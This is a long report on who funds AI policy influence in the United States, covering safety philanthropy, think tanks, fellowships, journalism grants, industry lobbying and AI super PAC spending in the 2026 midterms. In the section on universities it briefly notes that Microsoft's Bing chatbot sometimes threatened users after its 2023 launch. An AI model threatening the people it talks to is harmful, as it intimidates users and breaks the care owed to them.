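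Even a perfect total of policy spending would miss some influence, because much of the money spent training people who could later work in government would be recorded as fieldbuilding. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, quotes Berger as saying that philanthropy can build technical expertise before governments are ready to regulate, and that its experts are "the kinds of people who could then get hired by the regulators". In Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Cari Tuna similarly says that Coefficient Giving helps to train people working on AI safety and governance in government. Supporters see this as a public service, while Bordelon's critics see it as the start of cultural capture.

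### The policy share, year by year

Applying the rule to every entry in Coefficient Giving's grants database since 2022 would produce percentages that look more exact than they are. Berger wrote in 2025 that the database gave an "increasingly inaccurate picture" of the organisation's work, because it generally omits grants by donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna. Those other donors supplied about 15% of the money across all causes in 2024 and roughly a fifth in 2025. Filtering by subject is also unreliable. Longterm Wiki's *GovAI* lists the $3 million for that group in February 2025 under "Global Catastrophic Risks", although Open Philanthropy itself assigned it to risks from advanced AI.

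What the published totals can give is a set of limits, in millions of dollars.

| Year | AI total | Technical safety | Left for security, fieldbuilding and any policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | no comparable total | – | – |
| 2023 | about 46, on an older count | – | – |
| 2024 | 168 | 46 | 122 |
| 2025 | 351 | 157 | 194 |
| 2026 | over 1,000 expected | not stated | unknown |

If the totals include policy spending, it made up at most 73% of them in 2024 and 55% in 2025. The real share must have been well below that, since those percentages also cover training programmes, career support and security. If the totals exclude policy spending, they set no upper limit on it. For 2022 and 2023, even a rough percentage would be a guess.

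The best clue to the present scale is a Coefficient Giving job advertisement, *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy*, in which the organisation expects its new AI policy grantmakers to allocate "tens of millions of dollars per year", and sometimes substantially more. It is unclear whether each grantmaker would allocate that much or all of them together. If each does, several grantmakers giving $30 million apiece would exceed $100 million a year, and Muehlhauser's team has its own budget for governance abroad. A plausible range for policy in 2026 is therefore $50 million to $200 million, or 5% to 20% of the AI total. This range is inferred from a hiring plan, and actual grants could easily be lower because the team was still recruiting in the summer.

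The advertisement is also more explicit about political aims than most grant descriptions. The team wants to support "durable cross-partisan coalitions" and sought people who could build backing for AI governance that would survive a change of power. Grants for that purpose count as policy spending under any sensible definition.

### Why the early figures mislead

Comparisons that describe the safety side as tiny often rely on numbers from 2022 or 2023. Open Philanthropy spent roughly $46 million on AI safety in 2023, according to a figure that Longterm Wiki repeats. It gave more than $750 million across all causes that year, according to its *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, so by these figures AI safety was about 6% of its giving. That share was about a third by 2025, and AI may account for half in 2026.

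Giving appears to have grown more than twentyfold in three years, from the $46 million to the $1 billion expected for 2026. Some of that growth probably comes from counting more kinds of grants. The older figure may leave out grants for fellowships, courses and career advice, which Open Philanthropy ran through a separate programme for global catastrophic risks. The newer totals seem to include them. The sixfold rise from 2024 to 2026 in the organisation's own series is safer to quote.

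Comparing a company's lobbying in 2026 with a donor's grants in 2023 leaves out most of the donor's sixfold growth. The four biggest spenders on tech lobbying added only $8.5 million in two years, while Coefficient Giving's AI commitments rose by $183 million between 2024 and 2025 alone. Most of that increase ($111 million, by Berger's figures) paid for technical research, so it doesn't show that donors now outspend companies on policy.

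### The other donors

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* collected figures for the rest of the field in the summer of 2026. The largest are below, in millions of dollars. They cover AI safety as a whole, with no separate figures for policy.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
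| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 20 |

With a few smaller funds, the list adds up to about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving's share falls from nearly three quarters to a little over half, even though its giving more than doubles. The totals are approximate, and some money may be counted twice. Lightcone Commons, for example, gets its first funding from Moskovitz and other donors on the list.

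Longview mainly advises wealthy donors, and most of the money it directs goes out as their own grants rather than through Longview's funds. It directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice the 2024 amount. The $350 million estimate for 2026 is twice the growth in a running total on Longview's website during the first half of the year, so one or two very large gifts in those months would make the estimate too high.

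The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It made 89 grants in 2025 and planned to give between $20 million and $40 million in 2026. Tallinn is unusually direct about wanting to restrict AI. His stated priorities include speed limits, liability laws, veto committees and off-switches, alongside constructive projects such as AI for healthcare. Policy therefore probably gets a larger share of his money than of Coefficient Giving's, but the bulletin doesn't break the grants down.

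The OpenAI Foundation is the hardest funder to classify. It owns a large stake in OpenAI, and an OpenAI co-founder, Wojciech Zaremba, runs its programme on AI resilience, which covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. The bulletin counts it as a safety funder because of what it pays for. Classifying funders by the source of their money would put it with industry and reduce the expected total for safety funding in 2026 to about $1.5 billion.

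The bulletin's list leaves out the Future of Life Institute, which both makes grants and lobbies. Much of its wealth comes from cryptocurrency that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum network, donated in 2021. The tokens had a market value of roughly $665 million at the time, but their price was so volatile that the institute could not count on selling them for that much. A single gift like this doesn't fit in a table of annual giving, though it can pay for many years of advocacy.

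### How much more could come

The next donors may be people who work at AI companies. Berger told Ben Smith, Semafor's editor-in-chief, to expect about $40 billion a year in new American giving if Anthropic and OpenAI both went public, or four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends annually. That would still be less than a tenth of all US philanthropy.

Berger was restating an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. Ransohoff added up the likely charitable assets of the OpenAI Foundation and of Anthropic's founders and employees, and got about $370 billion. Giving away 10% of that each year would come to $37 billion, which Berger rounded up. The result depends heavily on the estimated assets and the rate of giving. At 5% a year, the minimum that US law generally requires of private foundations, the total would be $18.5 billion. TNW notes that annual giving could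 approach $100 billion if the companies' valuations doubled and donors also gave faster.

Anthropic has since met its half of the condition. It listed on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, and the company has pledged 5% of its shares. At that valuation, 5% of the company would be worth $75 billion on paper.

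These figures cover all charitable giving, not just AI safety. Berger told Smith that he had "basically no idea" how much new money would reach his organisation, because Anthropic's donors will each make their own choices. But even a small share could matter for AI policy. One per cent of $37 billion is $370 million, more than three times Bloomberg Government's figure of $109 million for tech lobbying in 2025.

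Such money would also be harder to call independent of the industry. TNW points out that much of the budget for scrutinising AI companies would come to depend on those companies' share prices. Coefficient Giving has dealt with a narrower version of this problem, since some of its AI money goes into for-profit companies. In October 2026 it announced that it would immediately donate any resulting equity to the Against Malaria Foundation. This prevents the organisation from profiting on its own investments but does not affect shares that its donors own.

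## Who pays for the think tanks, fellowships, research and journalism that policymakers use?

Congressional offices and federal agencies get much of their knowledge of AI from outsiders, such as think-tank analysts, visiting fellows, academics and reporters. Safety donors and AI companies both help pay them. The donors' payments are much easier to trace, because a private foundation has to list its grants and a company does not. Adding up the public payments would therefore make safety donors look like the main funders of AI expertise in Washington. They clearly are at a few institutions, but the public figures can't show whether they are across the whole field.

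### Think tanks

Open Philanthropy's largest known think-tank grants went to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and to RAND, a research organisation that has long advised the US government.

| Date | Recipient | $ million | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | CSET | 55 | Launch of the centre |
| 2021 | CSET | 42 | Further support |
| April 2023 | RAND | 5.5 | Technology policy training; a research fund |
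| May 2023 | RAND | 10 | Biosecurity |
| October 2023 | RAND | 10.5 | Training; RAND's graduate school; a China centre; a research fund |
| April 2024 | RAND | 2.5 | Training; a research fund |
| July 2024 | RAND | 5 | Several initiatives |
| August 2024 | RAND | 6 | Technology and Security Policy Center |
| May 2025 | RAND | 2.5 | The same four purposes as in October 2023 |

Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* lists the first CSET grant. Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reports the second, along with the biosecurity gift to RAND. Open Philanthropy also lists the first RAND gift and the $5 million one. The others appear in Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* and three similar entries, including its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research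 (2024)* and *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center*.

When CSET received the second grant, it announced that its total funding now exceeded $100 million over five years. Both grants came before the release of ChatGPT, so a comparison that starts in 2022 leaves them out, even though some of the money probably still paid for research after that.

Other foundations gave CSET much less. The Hewlett Foundation gave $3 million over three years from March 2022 for work on AI and cybersecurity (*Georgetown University*), and another $275,000 in October 2024. A CSET spokesperson told Politico in 2023 that the centre had "complete and independent discretion" over its research and recommendations, and that some of its researchers emphasised the harms of existing systems. That may well be right, but a donor that supplies nearly all of a think tank's budget still has a large influence,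 because it decides whether the think tank exists and roughly how big it is.

Funding a think tank can also help to supply government staff, even when the funder doesn't pay their salaries. Jason Matheny, founding director of CSET, which Open Philanthropy had funded, worked in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022 and brought in a CSET colleague, Benjamin Buchanan, to work on AI policy. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, but *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that the federal government reimbursed the university every month. Taxpayers thus paid for his government work.

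Matheny now runs RAND, and he could spend all seven gifts to RAND in the table at his discretion. The six that Open Philanthropy made for AI work total $32 million over a little more than two years. RAND told Politico that it had strict guidelines to stop any funder from influencing its analysis.

These gifts are hard to sort by purpose. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* lists a single $2.5 million gift for a training programme, a graduate school, a China studies centre and a fund for research useful to policymakers. The entry doesn't divide the money among the four and places all of it under risks from advanced AI, although much of a China centre's work presumably has little to do with those risks.

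Funders can also file grants under unexpected categories. In October 2021, Open Philanthropy recommended about $2.2 million over a year and a half for research and advocacy by a new think tank, according to *Institute for Progress — Policy Research*. Open Philanthropy filed the grant under innovation policy, so a search for AI grants would miss it even if some of the work concerned AI.

### What companies have to disclose

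The public may never learn that a company has given money to a think tank, because usually neither has to disclose the gift. A company's charitable foundation must list its grants, but not what the company gives directly. Many firms voluntarily name the groups they support without saying how much each one gets.

The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that tries to make the US government work better, thanks Google.org, Google's charitable arm, and Microsoft in its *2025 in review* for "generous multiyear support" of a new centre that trains federal, state and local officials to understand and use AI. The review doesn't give the amount, which is an example of how little readers can find out about this kind of funding. The training is more about using AI than regulating it. Still, both companies sell AI to governments, and officials who learn about AI on courses funded by its sellers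 could be open to cultural capture.

More is known about Meta's support for the American Edge Project, a 501(c)(4) advocacy group, but only through leaks and inference. The group's tax return for December 2019 to October 2020 showed a single donation of $4 million. Facebook, as the company was then called, had confirmed in May 2020 that it was contributing. Campaign for Accountability's *How Facebook-Funded American Edge Project Spends its Millions* concludes that Facebook was the only donor, which is a reasonable inference for that period. The next year's return showed $34 million from an anonymous donor. In a CNBC article that Newsio reposted, a person who worked with the group said this money also came from Facebook. The link between Facebook and the larger sum therefore depends on one unnamed source, and it became public almost two years after the group raised the money.

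That $38 million shouldn't count as spending on AI policy, because the American Edge Project was fighting antitrust bills at the time. It later turned to AI. Transformer's *Meta-funded group floods Facebook with anti-AI regulation ads* estimates that the group spent between $150,000 and $190,000 on more than 150 advertisements from February to June 2024. Most of them warned that regulation would hurt small businesses or let China overtake the United States. The advertisements ran on Facebook, so the money went back to Meta. The sum is small, but the case shows that a group a company funds to fight one policy can later be used to fight another.

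Build American AI, the advocacy arm of the super PAC network Leading the Future, was set up for AI from the start. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reports that its purpose is to run ads for the industry's legislative agenda in Congress and the states. Another CNBC article, reposted as Newsio's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy* (2025), reports that the group announced a $10 million campaign in November 2025 for a national AI policy that would override state laws.

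The group spent some of its money on recruiting supporters. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found that by March 2026 the group had spent $500,000 to $600,000 on online advertisements asking people for their contact details. The group claimed at least 500,000 supporters, which works out to about a dollar each. A congressional office that hears from these supporters might take them for a spontaneous movement, although they may sincerely agree with the message.

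By the end of August, Build American AI had about $50 million and was planning to defend data centres in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). That is more than Open Philanthropy's seven gifts to RAND combined. But the money is mostly for advertising, which targets voters and, through them, politicians, while the RAND gifts pay for people and research that officials consult directly. Build American AI doesn't have to name its donors, and Transformer could not establish whether any AI companies or executives had given to it directly.

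Safety groups can also keep their donors secret. Public First Action had raised nearly $50 million by early 2026, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players*. Anthropic's $20 million was the only disclosed gift, so more than half of the money came from undisclosed sources. Disclosure differs much more between private foundations and companies than between the safety side and industry.

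### Fellowships

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, whose fellows were the main subject of Politico's 2023 article, has grown a great deal since. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows in 2022. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on US tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants to the institute between 2022 and 2024. The largest was $11.8 million from Good Ventures in 2023 for general support.

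Most of the rest is harder to trace. About $17.7 million, nearly 60% of the total, came through four organisations that manage donor-advised funds. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity. The donor puts money in, takes the tax deduction and later recommends grants, but public filings name the charity as the giver. National Philanthropic Trust gave Horizon $7.5 million from such accounts in 2024 and listed the purpose as "health". Silicon Valley Community Foundation listed its $6.5 million in 2022 as "education". Some of this money could be Moskovitz and Tuna's, or all of it could come from other people.

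Horizon takes no government or corporate money, according to fundsforNGOs' *Horizon Institute for Public Service* (2026). But such a policy would still allow a personal gift from someone who owns shares in an AI company, and if the gift came through a donor-advised fund, outsiders would have no way to know. Good Ventures lists its grants, so the usual contrast between open foundations and secretive companies is fair in its case, but it overstates how open safety funders are as a whole.

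Estimates of how many people Horizon has placed vary because they count different things. Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*, a job advertisement from early 2026, reports more than 80 fellows in full-time placements since 2022. By July the programme had more than 100 fellows and alumni, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Horizon's review of 2025, quoted in Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service — Fellows Placed*, gives a figure of over 150. That figure includes everyone whom any of Horizon's programmes helped to move into technology policy, so it is not a count of fellows in government.

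Past fellows have worked at the Commerce and State Departments, the Senate Commerce Committee and the House committee on competition with China, as well as at think tanks. A mid-level fellow gets a $130,000 salary, plus $17,000 in place of benefits and $3,000 for professional development. At $150,000 per fellow, the $26.3 million Meta spent on lobbying in 2025 would pay for about 175 fellows for a year. Critics worry about fellowships despite the modest sums partly because a lobbyist has to ask for a meeting with an office, while a fellow works there every day, though under the supervision of its permanent staff.

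Companies pay for congressional fellows too. In autumn 2023 the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which has placed scientists in government for 50 years, sent six AI fellows to Senate offices. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who was advising both Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI, suggested the idea to the head of AAAS at a dinner in July and then asked friends at technology companies for money. Bordelon (2023) reported in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia contributed.

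Horizon also contributed $150,000, which makes this a rare case in which both sides' money can be traced to the same programme. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, told Bordelon the amount, and Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists the same figure among Horizon's grants. AAAS said the companies together supplied about 35% of the money, and that the rest came from foundations, nonprofits and individuals. Bordelon's article doesn't give the total cost or what any one company paid.

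Assuming each of the six fellows cost $100,000 to $150,000 for a year, the five companies together gave roughly $210,000 to $315,000, somewhat more than Horizon alone. The other donors could include more people from either camp. Even so, it would be wrong to label the six as industry fellows or as safety fellows. Two of them went to the offices of Senators Martin Heinrich and Mike Rounds, who already had fellows from Horizon.

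AAAS said that none of the companies could influence the choice of fellows or offices, as Open Philanthropy had said of its own role at Horizon. This addresses the suspicion that a company might plant a loyal employee, but fellows might still go easy on a funder they might want to work for later. That concern applies equally to safety donors.

Horizon's grants also reached other fellowship programmes. Impala lists $544,000 for the Federation of American Scientists, which has paid for technology staff in the executive branch, and $240,000 for TechCongress. TechCongress started with money from Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, but had stopped taking corporate money by late 2023. TechCongress' *Meet the Fellows* says the programme has placed 123 fellows in Congress over ten years and hoped to place 20 more in 2026. The grant to TechCongress is part of the safety donors' reach, but it is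 too modest to count all of those fellows as products of safety philanthropy.

Google and Facebook had a more visible arrangement with the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation. One of its technology fellows held a position "presented by" Google in Representative Barbara Lee's office, and another held one "presented by" Facebook in Representative Bennie Thompson's. Bordelon gives no amounts for these positions either. Zach Graves, who ran the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre technology policy group, thought the arrangement was probably legal but almost certainly unethical. He was more favourable to AAAS and TechCongress, which he thought gave Congress a useful stopgap while it lacked its own experts.

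Congress has too few experts on its permanent staff, so offices get expertise from whoever offers it. Travis Moore, who founded TechCongress, was working on a cybersecurity bill as a congressional aide when he found that nobody in Congress could answer his questions, so he went to a large technology company for help. Moore told Bordelon that two thirds of TechCongress fellows would like to stay in Congress but fewer than a third are able to.

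Companies can teach congressional offices about AI without paying anyone's salary. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* describes company-sponsored briefings that fill the gap with messages suited to the company. In 2026 the ITI Institute, a technology industry nonprofit, flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin, Texas, to meet executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia, Dell, Samsung and other companies. The companies were lobbying for preemption of state AI laws. Shaw (2026) reports in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* that the group included staff of the co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI task force. A trip gives a company far less time with an office than a year-long fellowship does, but the companies chose what the aides saw.

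### Universities

AI companies have had a large role in academic research for years. In 2020, Abdalla and Abdalla's *The Grey Hoodie Project* compared large technology companies' influence on AI research with the tobacco industry's influence on public health research. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), the study found that a large majority of the computer science faculty it examined had at some point worked for these companies or received funding or awards directly from them.

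The finding shows that ties to industry are normal among computer scientists, but it doesn't show how strong the ties are. A professor who won one small award years ago counts the same as one who spent several years on a company's staff. Computer scientists also move between universities and companies for reasons that have nothing to do with policy, and most of them never advise a legislator. The measure covers industry only, so it can't be set against a figure for safety donors, who fund academics too. (CSET is itself part of a university.)

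Companies also produce research themselves. In 2023, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the top 20 organisations by number of papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Casper and colleagues worry that company research skews the evidence available to regulators, even if every paper is honest, because a company can choose which problems to study and which results to publish. They give the example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which sometimes threatened users after its launch in February 2023. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what had caused them.

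Casper and colleagues' most concrete evidence concerns *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani et al., 2024), which argued that far-reaching AI policies should have to meet a high standard of evidence. They found that five of its 17 authors had company ties that the article did not disclose. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the other four had co-founded AI or data companies such as Databricks and Together.ai. The article was updated in October 2024 with a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but the note didn't name them.

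An AI researcher would probably have recognised most of the five, but a congressional aide might have taken them all for independent academics. The omission does not make the article's argument wrong, and Casper and colleagues are on the other side of the dispute, since they think demands for more evidence can delay the rules that would produce it. The disclosure problem is still real, and no filing requirement covers it, so readers depend on what authors choose to state.

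### Newsrooms

Safety donors also fund journalism about AI, mainly through the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. Its year-long fellowship includes nine months in a newsroom, during which Tarbell pays the fellows' salaries. Hosts have included Bloomberg, TIME, the Guardian, NBC News and the Los Angeles Times, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*.

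In September 2023 Open Philanthropy recommended $575,000 for the Tarbell Fellowship and for Training for Good, the nonprofit that received the grant. The amount later rose to $999,000, so totals that use the original figure are out of date. Longterm Wiki's *Training for Good — Operating Costs and Tarbell Fellowship* dates the increase to February 2025. Open Philanthropy placed the grant within its work on "growing and empowering the community of people focused on global catastrophic risk reduction". That purpose is awkward for a journalism programme because it suggests that the funder hoped for reporters who would share its concerns.

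Tarbell's recruiting is more mixed. *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open* tells candidates that journalists can hold AI companies to account and also "drive engagement with specific policy proposals". But when OpenAI complained about an NBC reporter whom Tarbell was paying, Tarbell told Semafor that it kept a strict firewall between its funding and its fellows' work (*AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*). The host newsroom also edits what a fellow writes, which limits what a donor could gain.

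The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism is fairly open about its funding. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Future of Life Institute and several smaller donors, most with years but no amounts. Tarbell has also announced that the Survival and Flourishing Fund would match other people's gifts up to $200,000. It refuses anonymous gifts of more than $10,000, according to *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, its profile on the donation site Every.org. Besides the fellowship, Tarbell gives reporters grants of $1,000 to $15,000 and publishes Transformer. Transformer's articles on the American Edge Project and Build American AI therefore come from a publication that safety donors help to fund.

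Technology companies also fund journalism, but usually not coverage of AI in particular. The *Index of Emerging Nonprofit Media and Donors* (Future of Media Project, Harvard, 2021) found that Google and Facebook directly funded many nonprofit newsrooms. OpenAI renewed a $5 million commitment to local news in July 2026 (Axios, *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news*, 2026). That is about five times Open Philanthropy's first grant for the Tarbell fellowship, but it covers a much wider subject.

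OpenAI also pays news organisations for the use of their articles. These payments are purchases, so they don't belong in a total of gifts, but they can still make a newsroom depend on a company it covers. Axios has an agreement that gives OpenAI access to part of its archive, and OpenAI helps fund its expansion into several cities. Axios says it keeps its editorial independence.

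## Which side spent more on elections?

In the 2026 midterms, super PACs that want stronger AI rules probably spent more than super PACs aligned with the AI industry. The best-known count puts the difference at $16.5 million, though the true gap looks smaller. Few people would have predicted this in August 2025, when the industry side had about $100 million in pledges and its main rival did not exist yet.

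### How the industry lost its lead

The industry's main network, Leading the Future, copied Fairshake, a super PAC through which cryptocurrency companies spent heavily on the 2024 elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the model, in which an industry builds up a large reserve, uses it to punish candidates who favour unwelcome rules, and backs possible allies in both parties. Leading the Future therefore has an arm for each party, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans. NOTUS reported that its lead committee had raised $50.3 million by the end of 2025. Nearly all of that came in four gifts of $12.5 million each, from Brockman, his wife Anna, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Andreessen and Horowitz each gave another $12.5 million in February 2026.

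Public First started a few months after Leading the Future to counter it, and has a similar structure. Its Jobs and Democracy PAC supports Democrats, its Defending Our Values PAC supports Republicans, and a third super PAC works with both parties. All three are tied to Public First Action, a nonprofit founded by two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart.

Early results did not clearly favour either network. Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) reported a good first night for Leading the Future in March and a mixed one for Public First, whose $1.6 million probably helped Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina take a lead of just over 1,000 votes. In the Illinois primaries two weeks later, candidates backed by AI and cryptocurrency money often lost, according to Fortune (2026). Leading the Future spent $1.4 million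 on Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost.

The industry side was well ahead at first, but the safety side had overtaken it by late June. Transformer runs a tracker that sorts AI-focused super PACs into "pro-innovation" and "pro-safety". In mid-April, it showed that pro-innovation committees had spent $8.15 million and pro-safety committees $3.56 million. By late June, the pro-innovation side had spent $22 million and the pro-safety side nearly $28 million, as Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*. Roughly three quarters of what the pro-safety side spent between those dates went to a single House primary in New York. By November 6, the pro-innovation side had spent $27.9 million and the pro-safety side $44.4 million, according to Gage (2026) in *The AI factions*.

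Donations to the industry side slowed after June. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that Leading the Future took in no new donations from July to September, and that Brockman withdrew a second gift of $25 million after a backlash from OpenAI staff. An aide to Ron Conway, another early donor, said Conway regretted giving anything. Hashim and Irwin write for Transformer, which safety donors help to fund, and they are clearly pleased by these setbacks. But the filings they cite are public, and Curi (2026) also reports Brockman's withdrawal in *AI safety money floods into political races*.

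New committees joined the other side. Guardrails Alliance gets its money from AI-industry employees and two teachers' unions. Tomorrow Together, led partly by a veteran of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, announced $4 million in spending in October. Gage classes both as populists, who worry more about who controls the technology than about the technology itself. Transformer's tracker lists both as pro-safety, but they differ from the foundations that fund AI safety research.

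Leading the Future's early fundraising seems to have helped its opponents raise money. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and is active in New York's effective altruism community, told Curi that he started giving because of it. He didn't want politicians to keep quiet for fear of "a very deep-pocketed and ruthless political entity". Adam Kovacevich, the technology lobbyist, told Rogelberg that Leading the Future was itself a direct response to Anthropic's growing involvement in AI legislation.

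### New York's 12th district

The New York primary was the most expensive contest between the two networks. Alex Bores, a state assembly member who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, an AI safety law, was running in Manhattan in a Democratic field that looked open.

Bores's rivals included Micah Lasher, another state legislator, and Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of John F. Kennedy. In March, Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* put Leading the Future's advertising against Bores at $1.95 million and the spending for him at $602,208. A poll by Public First Action, which had an obvious interest in the race, showed Bores with 20% of the vote, one point ahead of Lasher.

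Leading the Future ended up spending about $8.2 million against Bores. There are three published figures for the money on his side:

- $13.2 million from the Jobs and Democracy PAC, in Citation Needed's *Public First*, part of a tracker run by the writer Molly White.
- About $15 million from Public First, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.
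- $19 million from all pro-safety super PACs, according to Rogelberg.

The highest figure covers more committees, and some of it may come from two allies of Public First that Gage lists: You Can Push Back, funded by Chris Larsen, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ripple, and Dream NYC, funded by staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street. The $15 million is harder to explain. The lowest figure is most consistent with Sledge's finding that the two networks together spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing Bores.

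Bores lost to Lasher on June 23, even though AI groups spent more than twice as much supporting Bores as opposing him. Lasher, who won with 39% of the vote, also had $10 million of support from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York. Together with Leading the Future's $8.2 million, that brought the outside money against Bores to about $18 million, nearly as much as the pro-safety committees spent for him. Lasher was also expected to win, so the result is weak evidence of what either side's advertising achieved.

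The result was hardly a victory for the industry's policies either, since Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. He told the two AI companies on election night that "I won't be taking my cues from either of you", and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Kovacevich thinks both networks were partly sending a signal to other politicians, with Leading the Future warning that anyone who pushes for regulation without the industry's input becomes a target, and Public First showing that such people will have help. Bores told the Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of ...", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future, OpenAI-Linked Super PAC Network, Held Back* (2026).

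### Money promised, raised and spent

Much of the confusion about election money comes from comparing one group's fundraising with another's spending. The table separates them, in millions of dollars.

| Group | Reported as raised | Donations to super PACs on record | Spent on candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future and affiliates | over 140 (April) | 80.8 | 37.6 (early December) |
| Public First Action and its super PACs | over 80 (June) | 12.9 (late October) | 23.3 (late October) |
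| Guardrails Alliance | 11.7 (October) | – | at least 1.2 (mid-October) |
| Tomorrow Together | – | – | 4 announced (October) |
| Meta's committees | 65 in two of them | – | 1.9 |

Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports Leading the Future's own claim of $140 million, and Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* gives the $80.8 million and $37.6 million figures. Almost all of the $80.8 million had arrived by the April announcement. The $140 million claim is about $59 million higher. Some of that difference probably went to the network's advocacy arm, Build American AI, which had about $50 million by the end of August. Some may have been pledged but not paid, perhaps including the $25 million that Brockman later withdrew.

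The safety side outspent Leading the Future, which chose to keep much of its money. Leading the Future's lead committee had $31.5 million at the end of June, after passing $20 million to its two party arms, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). The network still had just over $20 million after the election, enough to close the $16.5 million gap in Transformer's tracker.

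Public First's money is harder to trace because most of it went to the nonprofit. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* reports that $20 million of the $80 million came in during ten days in June. By late October, Public First's super PACs had spent $10.4 million more than the donations then on record, probably because the filings lagged behind. The named donors include Anthropic employees, who gave about $3.2 million. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million of that, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*.

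Anthropic itself has given Public First Action $40 million. The first $20 million came early in 2026, and the second must have come after the end of June, when Axios reported that the company had given nothing more. Sledge says Anthropic stipulated that its money could not be used on elections. *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the first gift as restricted to education and public awareness. The $40 million therefore shouldn't be added to the super PACs' spending. But the restriction probably matters less than it sounds, because if Anthropic pays for public education that the nonprofit would have done anyway, that frees other donors' money for elections. The gifts from Anthropic's employees went straight to the super PACs and had no such limit.

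Meta had left most of its election money unspent. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an undated tracker, lists $45 million in a committee called American Tech Excellence and $20 million in another for California, both dormant. Meta had spent $1.9 million through two other committees, one for state races in Texas and one for state races in Illinois. Its spending may have risen since, but a count of federal election spending would not include state races.

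### Why the published totals disagree

Four totals have circulated, and they measure different things.

| Total | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer's tracker, November 6 | $72.3 million | Independent expenditures by AI-focused super PACs, on both sides |
| White's tracker, early November | $79 million | AI super PAC spending across 68 House and Senate seats |
| Curi, October 14 | $48 million | Safety groups and individual donors only |
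| Campaign Legal Center, September 29 | over $180 million | Gifts from AI companies, executives and investors |

The largest number comes from Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), which counts donations to super PACs and nonprofits, whether or not the recipients had spent the money, and includes Anthropic in the industry. The $50 million from Andreessen and Horowitz, $25 million from the Brockmans, $40 million from Anthropic and $65 million in Meta's dormant committees add up to $180 million. The Center may have used a different list, but these gifts show how its total can be more than twice what all the AI super PACs spent.

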